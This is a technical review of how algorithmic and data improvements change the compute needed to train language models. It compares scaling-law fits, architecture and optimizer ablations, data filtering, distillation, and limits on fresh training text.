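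Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dates and dataset sizes and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between text and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Evidence suggests the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the historical fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this difference would mean the historical fit overstates the growth rate by a factor of nine. If the same correction applied to all of effective compute, the yearly gain would shrink from 2.7 times to 1.12 times, and compute requirements would take over six years to halve.

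A ninefold error seems unlikely, though. Most versions of the historical formula leave out the irreducible loss E, so their exponents describe total loss, which falls much more slowly than the excess over E. This lowers both β and b, so their ratio needn't change much. Ho and colleagues report that including E didn't change their doubling times. Whitfill also presents the factor of nine only as a first estimate, since the two kinds of study differ in many ways. The objection still holds in general, and the best remedy is to run experiments in which one researcher controls both the methods and the compute.

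### Training old and new designs side by side

Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the main algorithmic changes since 2012. They began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
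| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Different schedule for lowering the learning rate | below 1.05× |

Most of these gains are small, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. For four changes made since 2017, the product is 3.55, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33 times. For all the changes since LSTM networks, which came before Transformers, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9 times. The measured gains depend somewhat on the method. Using individual training curves instead of fitted scaling curves gives 2.7 and 5.9, both still below the products.

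A likely reason is that developers adapt the parts of a recipe to one another. Removing one component from a modern model can therefore hurt performance more than adding it helped when it was first introduced. For this reason, a forecast built from a list of published speed-ups, each measured against its own baseline, may be unreliable.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total improvement of less than 100 times at this small scale, even with generous allowances for things they didn't test. The total includes factors of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The historical trend implies an improvement of 22,000 times. To explain the gap, they looked for improvements whose value grows with compute.

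### A steeper curve for Transformers

In the scaling runs described earlier, Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute exponent for excess loss of 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a Transformer in the style of 2017, and 0.093 for a modern one. These exponents determine how fast the gap grows. Suppose a 2017-style Transformer trained with compute C has excess loss proportional to C^(−0.089). For an LSTM to match it, its own compute raised to the power −0.067 has to fall at the same rate, so it needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. Dividing by C gives

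gain ∝ C^0.33

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore roughly doubles its advantage (10^0.33 = 2.1).

At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, this extrapolation gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by the 2020 rule. Switching to the Chinchilla rule multiplies that gain by the factor of 3.7 discussed earlier, and improvements that don't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, equivalent to a factor of 2.1 each year since 2012. On a log scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it.

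The LSTM runs stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate has to be extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 budget. The largest gap that Gundlach and colleagues observed between the two architectures was a factor of 29, so most of the estimated gain comes from extending two lines beyond the data. They tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the exponents by 25% either way. If the lines keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If only the exponents change and the fitted coefficients stay the same, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is too harsh, because it also changes the predicted losses where there are measurements, but even in the milder test the highest total is about 70 times the lowest.

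Poor tuning could also have affected the slope. The 2020 scaling law got its exponent wrong in large part because of errors in the settings of small models, and researchers know far less about scaling LSTMs than about scaling Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs and checked that a single-layer LSTM scaled better than a two-layer one, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search might find LSTM settings that narrow the gap.

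Estimates at larger scales suggest that the fitted gap may grow too quickly. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, put the gain from LSTMs to Transformers at 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the published fit implies roughly 130. Using historical data and a separate term for Transformers, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a much smaller gain of 6.6 times at 10²² FLOP, with an interval of 3.2 to 28. Their time trend may absorb some of the benefit of the new architecture, which could explain part of the difference, but hardly a factor of 50.

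However, the Transformer exponent of 0.093 falls within Porian and colleagues' range of 0.092 to 0.106, and a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage therefore seems likely to grow with compute. But its size at modern compute budgets is still very uncertain, and so is the amount of past progress it explains.

### Who benefits from a steeper curve

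A parallel shift of the scaling curve gives every developer the same proportional gain. If the gain is a factor of 2, a university with 10¹⁹ FLOP and a company with 10²⁶ FLOP each need half as much compute to reach the same performance as before. If the curve becomes steeper instead, the gain grows with compute, so a developer whose budget stays the same gets no further benefit after adopting the method.

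If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, the fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 1.7 each year, even if neither design changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* warns against mistaking one such improvement, used at ever larger scale, for a series of new ones.

This has a direct consequence for slower growth in compute. If training runs stop getting longer and compute grows 3.6 times a year instead of 5, the measured gain over the LSTM slows from 1.7 to 1.5 times a year. A forecast that treats compute and algorithms as independent would miss this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in a toy model:

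capability = min(Q, C)·C

Here Q is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise capability only while Q is below C. If compute stops growing, capability stops at C², however good the algorithms become. Real methods are unlikely to hit such a hard limit. The toy model is meant only to show why it matters whether the curve shifts or tilts.

A method that steepens the scaling curve can also take longer to discover, because researchers usually test ideas on small models, where it may show almost no advantage or even do worse. The developers with enough compute to notice the benefit also gain the most from it.

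The refitted Chinchilla law already includes the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so adding a yearly rate measured against LSTMs would count that gain twice. In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, the remaining gain is the factor of 2.6, or about 1.2 times a year if developers made those changes between 2017 and 2023. The historical estimate is much higher, at 2.7 times a year. The 1.2 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out better training text and tokenizers and covers only the components they examined. Even so, a forecaster who changes the reference method may need to remove much of the usual rate.

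### Whether optimizer gains last

Optimizers are a useful test case because developers can change them without changing the model. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of several sizes with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, and found nearly the same scaling slope for both, so AdamW's gain of 1.67 times looks like a parallel shift. Muon's reported advantage of about 40% over AdamW across scales fits the same pattern. At a rate of 2.7 times a year, a 40% gain equals about four months of progress.

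The runs with plain gradient descent were notably less stable, and their loss curve bent slightly at the start. Gundlach and colleagues also found it nearly impossible to scale these runs with batches above 128 sequences, and large training runs need much bigger batches to use their chips efficiently. AdamW's practical advantage may therefore grow with scale, even though the slopes in small experiments are almost equal. Ramani and Jain found a much larger difference in slope in a simplified mathematical setting, which is another reason to keep the question open.

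Gains can also shrink as models grow. Ho and colleagues warned in their 2024 study that specific tokenizers or training settings may become less useful at larger scales. Even slow shrinkage would add up. If a method multiplied efficiency by 1.4 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that multiplier fell by a tenth with every tenfold increase in compute, it would be only about 1.02 at 10²³ FLOP. A speed-up measured at one model size can't show whether the gain shrinks. Before adding an optimizer to a forecast, it makes sense to look for comparisons at several sizes, with the learning rate tuned separately for both optimizers at each size.

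### Frontier models and smaller ones

The effect of unequal developers is large enough to measure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer:

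log-odds of score = constant + 0.79·log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to one minus the score. Dividing a period or developer effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the compute-equivalent gain.

Progress shared by all developers was a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is roughly 3.4 times a year, close to the older estimates. This result partly answers Whitfill's objection because the formula allows some developers to be better than others. All of this gain came between the first and second periods. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, the total gain is a factor of 2.2, which isn't statistically distinguishable from no progress.

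Compute mattered much more for the best models. The top score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B in the first period to 85% for GPT-4.5 in the last, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted about 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, measured by the predicted scores of individual top models. Across all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the differences in score.

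Mertens and colleagues' figure for GPT-4.5's compute is probably too high. They use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run in its 2026 summary. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4 and the rest of the fit stayed the same, extra compute would still account for about 2.2 of the 2.5. They also repeated the analysis without any models from that source, and compute remained the main cause.

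Methods matter much more for small models. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developers' own methods contributing about equally. When smaller developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Nvidia and Microsoft were the most efficient developers by this measure. Small developers would need about 60 times as much compute to match them, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date.

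The compute estimates count only a model's own training, so some of these advantages may come from distillation or carefully chosen training text. Advantages from those sources would be hard for a frontier developer to reproduce. Mertens and colleagues also excluded reasoning models, so their results don't cover the main change in training since late 2024.

They found that how strongly scores depend on compute did not change significantly over time. This is weak evidence against a steepening curve within the Transformer family, at least for benchmark scores over two and a half years. It supports carrying the fitted slope forward and adding algorithmic progress as a multiplier. For the largest models, that multiplier should be close to the rate of shared progress, and 3 times a year is toward the upper end for loss. Forecasting the smallest model that can match today's best requires a much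 higher rate, and the result will depend heavily on who trains the model.

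## Adjusting for better training data

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include better training text, because a developer with more useful text can reach the same score with less compute. The simplest way to represent this in the loss formula is to raise g_D, the multiplier on tokens. If that is right, a law fitted to 2022 text now predicts an optimal model size that is too small and a token count that is too high. There is fairly good evidence that better text saves compute, but much weaker evidence that it changes the best model size.

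### How developers improve training text

Most training text comes from web pages, and many of those are spam, duplicates or badly extracted. A quality filter scores each document and drops those with low scores. Many filters look for text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia, which biases the dataset toward that source's style and topics. *ScalingFilter* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) instead runs two existing models, with 124 million and 774 million parameters, on each document and keeps the documents that the larger model predicts much better than the smaller one. Both models predict random characters badly and repetitive text well, so neither kind of text gets a high score.

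Developers also choose how to mix data sources. More code should help a model write programs, but if the total number of tokens is fixed, it leaves fewer for other data.

Another method is to have a model rewrite existing text in different words. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much a token of rewritten text is worth compared with a fresh token, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. The value depends on the model's size, the number of tokens per parameter and the amount of rewritten text, and the benefit levels off as the dataset grows. The same is true of text that a model trains on more than once.

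If a rewritten token is worth half a fresh one, a dataset with equal amounts of both has a g_D of 0.75 relative to the same number of fresh tokens. But rewritten text is a poorer substitute for fresh text in larger models, so a g_D measured on small models is probably too high for large ones.

Distillation goes further and has the model learn from the outputs of a stronger one, its teacher.

### Whether better text calls for larger models

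Under the refitted Chinchilla law, doubling g_D halves the best number of tokens per parameter at every budget. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its DeepSeek LLM models provides a test, because its researchers fitted the best split between model size and data on three datasets: an early version of their own training text, a later version, and the public dataset OpenWebText2. According to Li and colleagues, the exponent for model size was lowest on the early version, the poorest in quality, and highest on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek's explanation was that good text is logically clearer and easier to predict after enough training, so a larger model makes better use of it.

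On OpenWebText2, the optimal number of parameters grew as compute to the power of 0.578. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use 3.8 times as many parameters and 2.6 times as many tokens, which lowers tokens per parameter by 30%.

DeepSeek's result agrees with the prediction that better text favours larger models, but a higher g_D would not change the exponent. An exponent of 0.578 requires β to be about 1.37 times α, compared with 1.05 times in the refitted law. So if the result is right, better text changes the best ratio more as compute grows.

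The size of the effect is doubtful, because Porian and colleagues' exponent for OpenWebText2 was only 0.518. With that exponent, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by 22% over a thousandfold increase in compute, compared with 66% for DeepSeek's. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated text. If so, that alone could have pushed the best split toward larger models at high compute, because repeated tokens improve a model less. The rise in the exponent between the two versions of DeepSeek's text is better evidence, since the same team prepared both.

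Li and colleagues' filter gives some indirect support to DeepSeek's finding that better text raises the exponent. They reasoned that if this is true, good text should also show a larger performance gap between a small model and a big one, so they used that gap to select text. Models trained on the selected text did better on standard tests. However, their derivation assumes that A and the sum α + β are the same for all text, and real datasets may differ in both.

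The complexity of the text may matter too. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, generated artificial sentences from random grammars of increasing complexity. Pandey measured complexity by how far gzip, a common compression program, could shrink the text, then trained models of 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each dataset. The last column follows from the fitted exponents.

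| Compressed size, as a share of the original | α | β | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| 23% | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| 32% | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 45% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The harder the text is to compress, the larger the share of extra compute that should go into data. Pandey checked whether vocabulary size could explain this pattern, but the pattern persisted when every grammar used the same vocabulary. The share for data did not shift significantly between grammars that differed in other ways but produced equally compressible text.

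The individual fits look unstable, though. The published value of E for one dataset is −1,693, which is impossible for a loss. The coefficients make more sense as logarithms, but then E is zero for that dataset and 3.2 for the next one. The exponents could be partly compensating for that jump. They are also far steeper than any measured on ordinary text, so the direction of the trend is more informative than its size.

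Pandey's result is consistent with DeepSeek's if filtering mostly removes text that is hard to compress because it is noise. But useful text can also be hard to compress. A developer who replaces simple web pages with dense technical writing might improve the dataset and still need more tokens per parameter, so better data can raise or lower the optimal ratio.

Sous and Winer's model of rare features suggests one way that curation could change the exponent. In that model, the feature with rank j appears in a share j^(−1−s) of training examples, where s measures how quickly features become rare. D examples then reveal only about the first D^(1/(1+s)) features. This makes β smaller than α by a factor of 1 + s, and the best model size grows as

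N_opt ∝ C^(1/(2+s))

With s = 0.2, the exponent is 0.45. Curation that made rare but useful material more common could bring s down to zero, which would raise the exponent to at most 0.5, so this mechanism can't explain DeepSeek's 0.578.

Newer fits don't yet give forecasters a good basis for changing α or β whenever developers improve their text. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an α larger than β for its chemistry models, which favours data, and links this to redundancy, imbalance and gaps in the training data. The conflicting trends in *Skaling* don't isolate the effect of text either, because the architecture may also have influenced them.

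### Comparing datasets with the model held fixed

Loss is a poor way to compare datasets. Clean text is easier to predict than messy text, so a model trained and tested on clean text can have a lower loss without having learned more. Researchers therefore usually compare datasets by testing the models trained on them with the same benchmark questions.

Li and colleagues applied several filters to the same web text, each of which kept 70% of it. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens of each filtered version, using about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per run.

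| Filter | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 48.2% |
| Discarding the most and least predictable text | 50.2% |
| Matching a reference dataset by resampling | 50.5% |
| Classifier trained on reference text | 50.7% |
| Comparing a small and a large model | 51.3% |

Any of these filters is clearly better than none, but the differences between them are small. The scores alone aren't enough to calculate how much compute a filter saves, which also requires a curve of accuracy against compute for models trained on the unfiltered text.

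*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, does measure such curves. One public training recipe and one public dataset were chosen for each year from 2019 to 2025, and new models were trained on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is filtered by a classifier trained to predict what text will improve a model. All runs used the same tokenizer, and the best model size was found by search for each combination and compute budget. The models were tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

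At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 times over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7 times. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44. The measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the whole period. The essay concludes that data and recipes barely interact, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the joint gain is only a third of the product, which suggests that the two gains overlap considerably or that the estimates are noisy.

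Because of this overlap, data's share of the joint gain depends on whether it is counted before or after the recipes. On a logarithmic scale, the share is about nine tenths if data is counted first and about half if it is counted second. Either way, data matters at least as much as the recipe at this scale. The results probably also understate the benefit of the recipes, since many recipes include changes that keep large runs stable or reduce the compute needed for long texts, and these changes hardly help models this small.

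A rougher comparison also suggests that better data has made training more efficient. nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess at the factors behind this 600-fold fall in cost: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering for specific hardware and 8 from better data. GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of carefully selected educational text. The factor of 8 was chosen to fit the total, so it adds little to the evidence from the measured factor of 12.

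If better data simply raised g_D, a 12-fold gain (g_D = 12) would make the best model 3.6 times larger at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cut the best ratio from 18 tokens per parameter to 1.4. No such fall has appeared. Porian and colleagues found best ratios of 14 to 16 on RefinedWeb, a filtered dataset made after Chinchilla, at budgets similar to those in the essay's experiment.

One explanation is that junk text wastes parameters as well as tokens. According to the essay, small models gain so much from careful data selection partly because they have little room to store what they learn. Cleaner text would then raise g_N as well. If the 12-fold gain came equally from both multipliers, the best ratio would be about 17, nearly the same as before. Until someone publishes the best model size for old and new text under the same recipe, it seems safer to count better data as a gain in effective compute and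 leave the ratio unchanged.

The gain may not carry over to frontier models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text for their training runs, which need a lot of it. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can filter a fixed archive.

### How much algorithmic progress is data progress

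The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from improvements in training data. Forecasters usually count any progress that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic. Yet Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, with an almost identical architecture and training setup. Millidge credits more training data and, above all, data much closer to the tasks that developers test. He also cites developers' spending on data, noting that Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers.

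Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and differences in post-training could affect the comparison with Llama 2. He proposed a direct test in which models are trained with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute. The experiment on Patel's website is close to that test, and it supports Millidge's view of the relative importance of data.

The experiment measured a data gain of 1.51 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 40% of the 2.7-fold yearly gain estimated from the historical loss trend and less than a quarter of the 6-fold gain estimated from benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show that data explains most of the published rates of progress. Synthetic data, material written by paid experts and training environments for post-training could account for much of the rest, but the experiment covered none of them.

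Distillation was the most obvious possible cause of the fast progress, so Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models from their 2025 benchmark study. Progress still looks fast without them, at 6 times a year in the main estimate. The figure is 5 times a year when they estimate the effect of compute from the first generation of Llama, 4 from the second, and 20 from Llama 3.1. They distrust the last figure, though they had no strong reason to leave it out.

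This is evidence against distillation as the main cause, but it is only weak evidence about data in general, because removing distilled models leaves in every gain from filtering, better mixtures and expert-written text. Some distilled models probably remain too, since developers don't always disclose what they trained on. For example, in Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress, Anson Ho suggests that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Ho thinks better data is the likely source of most software progress but doubts that the numbers fully support this.

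Gundlach and colleagues' rival explanation is that a few old improvements became more valuable as compute grew. Raising their factor for better data from 3 to 12 would still leave their small-scale total under 400, far short of the historical 22,000. For more recent progress, data looks like the better explanation. According to Epoch AI's post, models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent improvements don't explain.

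Millidge's argument also applies better to benchmarks than to loss. The 2.7-fold estimate tracks loss, and practice exam questions do little to help a model predict ordinary text. Anyone forecasting loss should therefore not assume that spending on targeted data will keep the old trend going.

### Gains that depend on the test

The compute-equivalent gain from better data depends on the test used to measure it. In the experiment on Patel's website, The Pile did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, while the tests were mostly general questions in English. The Pile could have beaten OpenWebText on a test of programming or law. Millidge expects Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability nobody measures.

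Training toward well-known benchmarks makes the gain look larger than it is. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that later models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks and that test questions leak into training text over time. The post's author accepted both as important limitations. Each would make later models look more efficient on the index than they are at other work. Nobody has a good estimate of how large this effect is, so a gain that appears on several unrelated tests, including new ones, deserves more weight than a larger gain on one familiar set.

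### Compute borrowed from the teacher

Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example of distillation. It kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually count only the student's own training, which here gives a gain in compute efficiency of about 33 times. If the developer had to train the teacher first, the total would be 1.03 times the teacher's compute, so distillation would not reduce training compute. If ten students shared one teacher, each would account for 13% of the teacher's compute (10% for its share of the teacher's training and 3% for its own), a gain of about 8 times.

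The right figure depends on the forecast. A company that already has a strong model for its customers can reuse it as a teacher with little extra training, so a forecast for its next small model should count only the student's compute. The same is true for a competitor that can train on the stronger model's outputs, though Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that developers with little compute can overtake the leaders only by improving their own algorithms and data faster. A forecast for the most capable model yet should leave out the gain from a stronger teacher.

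## Adjusting for a limited supply of fresh text

The basic law assumes a developer can always find more text the model hasn't seen. When fresh text runs out, extra compute can only go into training on the same text again or into a larger model. Researchers disagree about how to divide the compute between the two, and the best split depends heavily on how the model is trained.

### How much text is left

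Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and already allows for some repetition. They expected training datasets to match this stock in size between 2026 and 2032.

*Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training (the initial training on general text) quadruples. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, quadrupling the compute roughly doubles the optimal number of training tokens.

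Under the same law, the optimal dataset for a training run the size of Grok 4's in mid-2025 is 36 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, the optimal dataset will reach 300 trillion tokens, the estimated stock of text, in roughly early 2028. At the low and high ends of the interval for the stock, the date would be late 2026 or late 2029.

Those dates assume dense models, and sparse models use more text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. With as much compute as Grok 4 and the same number of tokens per active parameter as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model would need about 240 trillion tokens, most of the estimated stock. Text also becomes scarce sooner in fields such as mathematics and code, and in languages with little written material.

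Suppose a developer has U unique tokens and can't get more. Training compute is then

C = 6 · N · U · (number of passes)

so a larger budget can pay only for more parameters or more passes. The developer can also change the regularisation, meaning the training settings that discourage a model from memorising its text. Synthetic text can add to U, but only within the limits described in the previous section.

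### What a repeated token is worth

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. At a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text.

Their law replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

D_eff = U · (1 + R_D · (1 − e^(−r/R_D)))

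Here r is the number of passes after the first, and R_D is a fitted constant, about 15.4, that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Four passes over a text are then worth as much as 3.7 times that amount of fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP would have only about 0.1% higher loss if it made four passes over a quarter of the text instead of one pass over all of it.

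Repetition can therefore make up for much of a moderate shortage. In the earlier example of a developer with 1.36 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a single pass led to a 740-billion-parameter model with a loss of 1.929, compared with 1.921 if text were unlimited. With D_eff in the same formula, the best model has about 260 billion parameters and is trained for 2.8 passes, and its loss of 1.922 recovers about 90% of the difference.

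The full law also limits the value of extra parameters. It discounts parameters beyond the model size that the basic law would pair with U tokens, using the same kind of formula with a constant R_N. With Muennighoff and colleagues' value of 5.31 for R_N, a model can never be worth more than 6.3 times the matched size. This limit is tighter than the one on repetition, so under the law, developers should increase passes faster than parameters.

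### Why a refit reversed the advice

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues traced that advice to the base law in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted E, A, B and the exponents to data from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments instead of their own. Both sets of experiments used C4, a public web dataset, but they differed in text preparation, tokenizer and training code.

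The borrowed coefficients explained only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' 29 single-pass runs, where repetition can't have caused the poor fit. Refitting the base law to those runs raised the figure to 99%. When Lovelace and colleagues then refitted the repetition law, R_N rose from 5.31 to 3,294, which effectively removes the limit on model size. The discount for extra parameters had mostly compensated for errors in the base law.

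Without the discount, the law recommends larger models and fewer passes than its base law does, whereas the original law recommended smaller models and more passes than its own base law. Because the base law also changed, the recommended model did not necessarily become larger. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the original law and a refit to C4 runs both recommend about 190 million parameters and 35 passes.

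### When more passes do harm

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't describe overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. In the formula, extra passes over the same text eventually become useless but never make the model worse. The researchers removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

Lovelace and colleagues trained their own models on FineWeb, a filtered web dataset. The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and made up to 16 passes over 50 million to 800 million unique tokens. (Single-pass runs used up to 6 billion.) The simplest version of their law counts every repeated token as fresh and then adds a penalty:

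L = E + A/N^α + B/(total tokens)^β + P · r · N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeat passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. This one-constant version explained 95% of the variation among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for Muennighoff and colleagues' form. A four-constant version explained 99%. In it, doubling the number of repeat passes multiplies the penalty by 3.2, so each further pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

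They tested each law by training the models it predicted to be optimal. The comparison below used 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law, fitted to the FineWeb runs | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla form, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' form | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
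| Four-constant penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The test clearly supports the larger model for this training recipe. However, Lovelace and colleagues summarise their finding as advice to put extra compute into model size once repetition becomes harmful, and their formula supports this only if a developer has to use the extra compute on one model. With 250 million unique tokens, the formula predicts the lowest loss at about 400 million parameters and six passes, which takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using more compute than that would raise the predicted loss, even with a larger model.

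The results from their trained models roughly agree. Perplexity fell from 23.4 to 22.9 as the budget rose from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but doubling the budget to 10¹⁹ FLOP brought no further improvement, with perplexity at 23.1.

### A best size for a fixed dataset

*Practical Scaling Laws* treats overfitting as a property of the model's size and dataset, regardless of how many passes the model makes. Its formula is

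L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and T is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats. The three parts of h describe a model that is too small, one trained too little, and one that is too large for its unique text. When h is small, the formula behaves much like the Chinchilla law with an added overfitting term.

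With unlimited compute, b/T^β disappears. Making the model larger then reduces the first part of h and increases the last, and setting the derivative to zero gives the best size:

N* = (α · a · U^δ / (γ · c))^(1/(α+γ))

The constants fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' C4 runs give a best model size with unlimited compute, N*, of about 260 million parameters for 250 million unique tokens. N* grows as U^0.72, where U is the number of unique tokens, so ten times as much text supports a model about five times as large. With limited compute, the best size is smaller and rises towards N* as the budget grows. Their paper says that more compute eventually requires a smaller model, but its equation doesn't imply that.

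Extra passes never hurt in this law because its L is the lowest loss reached at any point in training. A developer who sees the loss start to rise can go back to an earlier version of the model. Lovelace and colleagues instead recorded the loss at the end of each run, so their penalty includes damage that stopping early could avoid. This difference in measurement accounts for part of the disagreement over whether repetition is harmful.

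Text can also be scarce because it is expensive. *Practical Scaling Laws* gives an example with a fixed total budget, in which the price of data relative to compute rises a thousandfold, from roughly that of web text to that of expert-labelled examples. The best dataset shrinks from 120 billion tokens to 860 million, the best model shrinks about twentyfold, and the number of passes over the data rises from about 3 to 1,250. These figures are only illustrative because they depend on assumed overfitting constants, but they show why a scaling law for web text may be a poor guide to expensive specialist data.

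### Stronger regularisation

The most common form of regularisation in language models is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. The usual strength is 0.1. Raising it to 1.0 cut Lovelace and colleagues' overfitting constant P by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cut P by 96%.

Stronger weight decay also raises the fitted irreducible loss E, from 1.84 at a strength of 0.1 to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. It is therefore worse when text is plentiful and helps only when the model repeats its text enough. With 250 million unique tokens, a strength of 1.0 begins to outperform the usual setting at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3, and perplexity was still falling as compute increased.

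Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual one.

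With that tuning, loss fell steadily with model size and closely followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

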